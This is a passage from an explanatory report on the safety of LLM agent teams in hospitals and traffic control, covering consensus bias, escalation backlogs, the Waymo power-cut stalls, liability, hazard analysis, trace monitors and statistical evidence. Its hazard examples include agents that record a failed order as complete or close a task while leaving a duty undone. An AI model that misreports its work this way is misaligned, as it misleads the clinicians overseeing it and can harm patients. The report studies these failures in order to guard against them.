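Wrong advice can look even better supported when it comes from a team, because several agents may recommend it. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all three agree. If their mistakes are independent, their shared answer is right about 98% of the time. If they share one outcome in 60% of cases, as in the earlier voting example, it is right only about 85% of the time, although the doctor sees the same three matching opinions.

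Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, call this appearance a "veneer of consensus" and warn that clinicians may find it hard to challenge. Experiments outside medicine support the concern. In *The More, the Stronger?*, people discussed two paintings with either one or five AI agents, and the opinions of those who talked with five shifted more.

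*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested people on tasks with correct answers, including one about income. The more an AI panel agreed, the more participants relied on its majority answer. This is partly reasonable, since agreement can be evidence that an answer is correct, but in some tasks the people who felt more social pressure also relied more on the majority. Panels can still help people answer correctly. According to a summary of the experiment, there were 348 participants, and accuracy on the income task was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three, with no further gain from five.

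Neither experiment tested clinicians, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown. Xie and colleagues recommend showing the doctor where the agents disagreed, which is a sensible precaution. In many teams, an orchestrator hides these disagreements by merging the agents' opinions into one fluent answer before anyone sees them.

### Several agents in one control room

An operator may have to follow the agents' conversation while the situation changes. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, examines this problem in a nuclear power plant, where agents watch alarms, look up procedures and challenge one another's claims, but do not control anything. The paper presents a design argument and reports no experiment.

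An LLM agent works from a snapshot of the conversation and, unlike people in a meeting, can't see when someone else is about to speak. While it writes, another agent may settle the matter or an alarm may change. Several agents can therefore answer the same question at once, and their replies can trigger more replies.

Suppose a traffic operator reports a blocked tunnel to six agents. Each agent responds, then comments on each of the other five responses. That makes 36 messages, which take the operator six minutes to read at 10 seconds each. The only message that mentions an approaching ambulance could be anywhere in the list.

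An agent's silence can also mislead an operator. If an agent has crashed or timed out, the other agents may treat its lack of objection as agreement. Hildebrandt suggests that an agent with nothing to add should send a short "pass" message that gives the reason, for example, that the question is outside its role. The software should log these messages without triggering further replies.

Hildebrandt also recommends letting the operator address one agent at a time and pause every agent in the room. Someone who returns after a break should be able to ask what has changed, what the agents disagree about and which information is out of date. A designer could test this by having an operator leave the room, return and describe the situation. If the operator can't do so quickly, the system is not giving enough support, even if each message is good.

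### When every agent asks at once

Escalating difficult cases to a person reduces the reading, but someone still has to answer. If 200 agents each escalate one case an hour and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take

$$200 \times 1 \times 3 = 600 \text{ minutes of work per hour}$$

This would keep ten people busy without a break. In practice the organisation would need more, because requests arrive unevenly and people need rest.

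Now suppose a storm hits the city and each agent escalates six cases an hour. The ten reviewers can handle 200 of the 1,200 requests, so after one hour 1,000 are waiting. If reviewers take requests in order, a new request will wait five hours. Even after the storm ends, ten reviewers will never clear the backlog, because normal requests take up all their time. Two extra reviewers would need 25 hours to clear the 1,000 requests left from the first hour.

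In an emergency, the agents all face the same unusual event, so their errors and questions are likely to rise at the same time. The average escalation rate on ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers a city needs in an emergency.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened with Waymo's robotaxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The robotaxis are a fleet of self-driving cars, not a team of LLM agents, but they too depended on a limited number of people for help.

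Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays worsened existing congestion.

More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

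Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of February 2026. They answer requests from the cars but do not monitor the cars continuously. If 70 staff had been available in December, and each of 1,500 stalled cars had needed one three-minute review, they would have taken over an hour to complete the reviews. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when it would have more capacity for such events.

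Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. One car that stops and asks for help may be safe, but hundreds doing so can block a city.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce requests for remote assistance, but it also removes some human checks, so the cars must be able to make those decisions safely on their own. US Senator Ed Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

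### Who is liable for a team's mistake?

Suppose the man in the ambulance receives a harmful dose. The intake agent dropped the word "maybe", and the dosing agent calculated correctly from the number it received. The developer built a handoff form with no space for a source, the hospital bought the system, and a doctor approved the dose after reading a summary. All contributed, but no single action explains the harm. Xie and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands".

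Their review covers 21 publications on the ethics of healthcare agent teams, eight of which are themselves reviews. It collects arguments and proposals, so it cannot show how courts would decide such a case. The publications describe responsibility as spread among developers, hospitals and clinicians, with no clear place for an injured patient to seek redress.

Good records would at least help investigators find where the error began. Xie and colleagues propose logging, for each action, which agent acted, what it received and produced, how confident it was, which agent used the result, and whether a person overruled it. The log should also be hard to alter. In the ambulance case, it would show that the intake agent presented an estimate as fact. But it would not settle whether the developer should have prevented this or the doctor should have noticed.

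Wu and colleagues say that AI developers expect doctors to review every output and take responsibility for it. The best argument for this is that the doctor can examine the patient and refuse the advice. That argument is much weaker when the doctor has one minute per case and can't see what the agents told one another. Doctors would then carry the legal risk for errors they had little chance of catching. The review also cites experimental work by Yousefi and colleagues in which people credited an AI system for successes but blamed themselves for failures.

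One proposal in the review would divide liability between the vendor, who would answer for the system's technical accuracy within stated limits, and the clinician, who would keep final authority over clinical judgments. This gives the vendor a reason to test its product honestly, but it works less well when every agent meets its own accuracy target and the error comes from how they interact. Agents may also behave in ways nobody foresaw, which complicates a negligence claim because negligence usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable.

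Arguably, the hospital should also be liable, because it chooses the system, connects it to patient records and decides how many cases each doctor must review. If it gives a doctor 200 approvals an hour, it is partly responsible for the errors the doctor misses. But a hospital that rents a model usually can't inspect or retrain it. Dividing liability according to what each party controls seems fairer than assigning it all to the last person who clicked "approve", but it requires contracts and logs that show who controlled what. Xie and colleagues warn that until the rules are clearer, fear of lawsuits may discourage hospitals from using these systems at all.

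They also describe limiting what agents can do alone, based on how risky and reversible each action is. An agent could draft a document alone, but a clinician would confirm its interpretation of a scan, and any action that affects treatment would need explicit approval. Cases would go to a human when agents disagree or confidence is low. This would focus human attention where it matters most, as long as the hospital has enough reviewers.

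### When a patient's agent contacts the hospital's agent

Responsibility is harder to trace when the agents belong to different organisations, as is starting to happen with medical appointments. In October 2026, the scheduling company Zocdoc began letting AI agents search for doctors and book visits for patients. Hughes (2026), in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, reports that agents must register with the company and get the patient's consent before they book or cancel. Zocdoc says traffic from AI agents has grown almost 30-fold since July.

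Clinics are automating their side too. Amazon's Connect Health agents can now answer patients' calls and handle several requests in one conversation, according to *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026). An Amazon executive said health systems report that up to 60% of calls are about routine matters, such as appointments and refills. Another executive hopes to build agents for the patients themselves within the next year.

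Suppose a patient tells a personal agent, "I need to see a heart doctor because I wake up breathless." The agent requests a routine cardiology appointment without mentioning the breathlessness, and the clinic's agent books one in three weeks. Both agents have completed their tasks, but nobody at the clinic knows about a symptom that may need urgent attention. Registration and consent would not prevent this, because they establish who sent the request and whether the patient agreed to it, not whether it includes everything the clinic needs to know.

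If the patient then collapses, the clinic's log will show an ordinary booking. The missing sentence will be in the records of the company that runs the patient's agent, and that company may have no contract with the clinic. The clinic could reduce the risk by having its agent ask every caller, human or AI, about urgent symptoms, although a patient's agent might answer without checking with the patient.

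Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, says health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). A health system that builds the patient's agent can keep both sides of the conversation in one log, but it also becomes more responsible for what that agent leaves out.

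## How could such a system be shown safe enough?

Engineers usually show that a system is safe by working out how it could hurt someone, setting requirements to prevent that, and testing whether the system meets them. Agent teams make each step harder, and no one appears to have published a safety case for a team of LLM agents in healthcare or transport. Researchers have proposed judging how the team handles a whole case instead of judging each agent separately, and releasing a team in stages. These ideas are sensible but mostly untried. Even thousands of error-free cases cannot rule out a rare, fatal mistake.

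### How a safety case works

*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a safety case as developers' argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, a traffic signal could give two crossing streams of traffic a green light at once. Engineers would forbid that combination, install a conflict monitor, and force faults to test whether the monitor turns the lights to flashing red. The safety case connects the danger to the requirement and the test, so a critic can see which step to question.

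The study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* follows the same order. The researchers plan to analyse the hazards, turn them into requirements for the AI, and then test it in simulation.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the safety of the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis (severe infection with organ failure). They defined four types of dangerous decision, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and looked for them at 984,269 points in stored intensive care records. Doctors had made these decisions 21,489 times. The AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and a version retrained with penalties for such decisions would have made 18,929.

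Doctors may have had good reasons that the records do not show, and there is no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure. The result also shows that a penalty during training makes dangerous decisions less likely but does not eliminate them. A hospital that wanted to eliminate them would also need a rule-based filter.

### Why agent teams are harder

The AI Clinician could choose only among 25 combinations of doses, but an LLM agent can write almost anything. Nobody can list its possible inputs either, because patients can describe the same pain in countless ways. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can check a deterministic agent by examining the action it takes in every situation; this is impossible for an LLM agent in a busy hospital.

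The same case can also produce a different result on a second run, so testers have to run each case many times and decide which differences are acceptable. A team built from good components may still not perform well, as the Stanford study of abdominal pain found. Some requirements are hard to write down. An engineer can test whether a green light lasts at least 10 seconds, but to test whether a team "escalates appropriately", experts must first decide what it should have done in each case.

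Safety evidence also goes out of date. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. After such a change, the old test results describe a system the hospital no longer uses.

Many ordinary engineering methods still work, however. Mirto and colleagues note that control engineers have long dealt with outdated sensor readings, and programmers have long dealt with software whose steps run in an unpredictable order. A tester can check the format of every handoff, corrupt a message on purpose, or require approval before anyone changes the model version.

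Bellay and colleagues suggest treating agents' mistakes as safety engineers treat human error. Those engineers assume that even a good pilot will sometimes make a mistake, and they design the surroundings to limit the damage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ten copies of one model might all misread a chart in the same way, which ten nurses are unlikely to do.

### A hazard analysis of the emergency department team

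System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one method that suits agent teams. It covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts, so it can identify possible accidents in which every component works as designed. The analyst names the harm to avoid, maps who controls what, and asks how each command could cause that harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four possibilities: nobody gives the command, someone gives it when it is harmful, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough.

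The three-agent team that diagnoses abdominal pain might, for example, never order a CT scan for a patient with appendicitis. It might order one for a pregnant patient without weighing the radiation, or order one too late, after the appendix has burst. How long an action lasts hardly matters for a single scan, but it would for a drip.

Here is how an analyst might work through the missing scan:

| Possible cause | Requirement | Evidence |
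|---|---|---|
| The team relies on a near-normal blood test from early in the illness | Each result carries the time of the sample, and worsening pain triggers a new test | Replays of real cases with old results |
| The results belong to another patient | Software checks each result against the laboratory's own record | Tests with results swapped before the first handoff |
| The interpreting agent reports a borderline value as "normal" | The diagnosing agent receives the number and the normal range | The same cases with and without the numbers |
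| The order fails, but the agent records it as complete | Only a confirmation from the radiology system closes the order | Tests with the radiology connection switched off |
| The team settles on a stomach bug and the doctor agrees | The doctor sees which serious conditions the team has not ruled out | A trial in which doctors review planted errors |

Ordinary software can enforce much of what is in the first four rows. The last row depends on people, so evidence for it is the most expensive to gather. The analyst also has to study the opposite hazard, unnecessary scans, because a team could avoid missing any needed scan by scanning everyone.

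Published analyses come close to this but don't cover it. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to doctors who work with diagnostic software, but not to LLM agents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an LLM tool that helps engineers perform hazard analyses. The analysis found hazards such as an unlogged model call and a system description altered to steer the results. This suggests that STPA can handle software built around an LLM, but it cannot show that the method finds every hazard.

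Mirto and colleagues found no safety cases among 47 papers mainly about multi-agent systems. This is partly because they put papers centred on a safety case into a separate regulatory group.

### Judging the whole case

A hazard analysis gives testers a list of things to look for. Mirto and colleagues propose using software monitors to look for them in the full execution trace of each case while the agents are still working on it. In their surgical ward example, a monitor that compared the age of the kidney results with the 60-minute limit would have stopped the case at the second step, before the agents drafted any advice.

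Their traffic example, also invented, shows why one monitor is not enough. Fog settles on a highway, and a monitor flags the scene for human review because the camera images no longer resemble the conditions in which engineers tested the system. While the review is pending, the agent classifies an obstruction as low-priority debris, although it had classified an almost identical scene as a hazard in a replay. It also relies on an outdated map. The handoff to the roadside service comes too late, and nobody can replay the images afterwards to find out what went wrong.

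A monitor should block any action that breaks a hard safety limit, however good the team's record. Failure rates are better for spotting trends than for deciding whether to allow an action. If 2 of 25 recommendations are unsafe, the observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%. That range holds only if the recommendations are independent, and successive steps in one case seldom are.

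A case can also go wrong even if no single action breaks a rule. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests. The patient is travelling when a test is due. An agent postpones it, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was in range, and closes the task. A doctor might approve each step, but closing the task removes the only reminder, so the test may never happen.

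One proposal is a ledger of unfinished duties that the agent cannot mark as complete by itself. The postponed test would stay in the ledger, with a deadline and a named person responsible, until a clinician had reviewed a result for the right patient. If the deadline approached without a confirmed test, separate software would stop the agent from postponing the test again or changing the dose, and would alert the clinic.

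Liu and Liu propose that each hospital maintain a "trajectory safety case" covering what the agent may do, which duties remain open, who can take over, and whether the evidence is still current. They would also test takeovers by interrupting the agent at random and checking whether a clinician can work out what has happened and what still needs doing. Counting completed tasks would not reveal this. On one benchmark they cite, PatientAgentBench, agents completed 93–100% of tasks but scored from 32% to 88% on triage quality.

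Nobody has tested whether the scheme makes patients safer, and it could burden clinicians with needless alerts. Research on keeping evidence current is also scarce. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating agents. Of these, 105 mainly examined how well agents perform tasks, and only 14 mainly examined whether the evidence remains valid as conditions change.

### Releasing a team in stages

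Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each with more potential for real harm. An organisation starts with simple simulations, moves to a realistic but isolated copy of the workplace, then runs a small supervised pilot, and only then fully deploys the team of agents, with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous one, the organisation should find out why before going further.

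Simulation lets testers provoke rare failures instead of waiting for them. They can withhold a fact from one agent, disconnect a tool, or replace an agent with a faulty one. But a simulation may leave out something that causes failures in practice. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when testers trust the simulation less. With a factor of 10, a hospital whose team of agents failed in 0.1% of simulated cases would plan for failures in 1% of real cases. Reid and colleagues give no formula for choosing the factor, and multiplying doesn't help if the simulation produced no failures, because the estimate remains zero.

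A pilot can also mislead, because close supervision can hide faults that appear when people step back. Suppose the AI in Utah's first phase fails to ask a patient about bleeding, and a doctor asks instead. This protects the patient, but unless someone records the AI's omission, the state may move to the next phase without knowing about it.

Sabir and colleagues set out a similar path for transport, in which a system earns more authority as the evidence improves:

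| Stage | What the system may do | What its operator should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Inform the people who decide | The source of each claim, its uncertainty, and any conflict between sources |
| Simulated action | Take limited actions in a simulator | Safe handling of rare events and broken tools, with independent monitoring and a way to undo actions |
| Supervised trial | Act in real traffic within set limits | How often people or backup controllers stepped in, what failed, and how long decisions took |
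| Routine use | Keep acting within those limits | A long record of incidents, with independent audits |

They also propose that researchers compare four setups under the same conditions: a conventional controller, an LLM alone, an LLM that directs the same controller, and that combination with every safeguard added. This would show whether the LLM contributes anything and how much the safeguards reduce performance. None of the four signal-control and public-operations systems in their review had a comparison that isolated the LLM's contribution.

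Existing standards address part of the problem. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers vehicles that work as designed but not well enough to be safe, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in vehicles. For traffic signals, Sabir and colleagues point to general frameworks for managing AI risk. They caution that none of these standards shows that a particular system is safe.

### How much does a clean record prove?

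Suppose a team has handled $n$ independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well for more than about 30 cases. The table uses the exact formula:

| Cases without a failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
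|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The first phase of the Utah pilot covers 250 patients. Even if doctors had found nothing wrong, a failure rate of 1.2%, or 120 bad renewals in every 10,000, would have remained possible. If only ten of those patients took blood thinners, a perfect record for those ten would be very weak evidence that renewing blood thinners this way is safe.

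Tests that allow some errors prove less. Legion Health must exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, so it can pass with four disagreements. Even then, its true disagreement rate could be about 3.6%.

The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 250 apparently clean cases allow a true rate of 2.4%.

Shared causes can weaken the evidence much further. Suppose a developer creates 300,000 test cases by rewording 300 patient stories 1,000 times each. If the team gets every version of a story right or every version wrong, the developer has only 300 independent cases, and the bound is 1% instead of 1 in 100,000. Real cases can also lack independence when they involve the same patients, hospital or model.

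Updates limit how much evidence can accumulate about any one version of the system. A department that sees 200 patients a day would need just over four years to reach 300,000 cases. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, each version handles only about 36,500. Even a perfect record over those cases would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8 in 100,000, and testing would have to start again with the next version unless someone could show that the change did not affect safety.

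A safety case can reduce the number of trials by testing two layers of protection separately. If the team proposes no harmful action in 3,000 cases and a separate check catches all of 300 planted errors, the upper bounds are 0.1% for the rate of harmful proposals and 1% for the rate of missed errors. Multiplying them gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 for a harmful action being proposed and missed, after 3,300 trials. The confidence that both bounds hold may be as low as 90%.

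However, the multiplication is valid only if the check catches the team's real errors as reliably as it catches the planted ones. If the check misses half of the team's real errors because it shares the team's blind spots, the combined bound is 1 in 2,000. Evidence that the two layers fail for different reasons can therefore be worth more than another 100,000 routine cases.

### What regulators require

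The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. In the 2024 text, these include safety components used to manage road traffic, systems that triage emergency patients, and AI in many medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Providers must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

These duties do not apply yet, because a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. An emergency department could therefore face an earlier deadline for a triage agent than for a diagnostic agent that counts as a medical device.

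Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards, and that a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply. Medical devices must already meet other binding rules, including monitoring after sale. In transport research, by contrast, only one of the 35 mobility studies that Conti and colleagues reviewed included even a partial risk management system, although research prototypes do not need to meet the standard for a product on the market.

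In the United States, the main question is whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A team of agents that orders tests on its own does not qualify. A team that only advises might not qualify either if its orchestrator merges several opinions into one answer that the doctor cannot trace back to them.

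For AI that does count as a device, final FDA guidance lets a manufacturer agree on planned changes with the agency in advance. This suits a company that controls its model better than one that rents a model from a vendor who decides when to update it. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft. Mirto and colleagues find the American and European documents fairly clear that records must be traceable and changes controlled, but much less specific about how to turn an agent's traces into evidence a regulator can review.

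Utah's waiver for Doctronic leaves much of the evidence-gathering until after launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has left most measures of benefit until later phases, and it can require changes if it sees new risks. Gathering evidence after launch produces data from real patients quickly, but those patients bear some of the risk. The waiver covers only state law.

None of these rules appears to set a specific test for how agents interact. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems. That is broad enough to cover a bad handoff between agents, but it does not specify what to test or how many cases to run. A hospital might buy a test-ordering agent from one company and a diagnostic agent from another, each with its own safety evidence,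 and connect them before anyone has tested the handoff.
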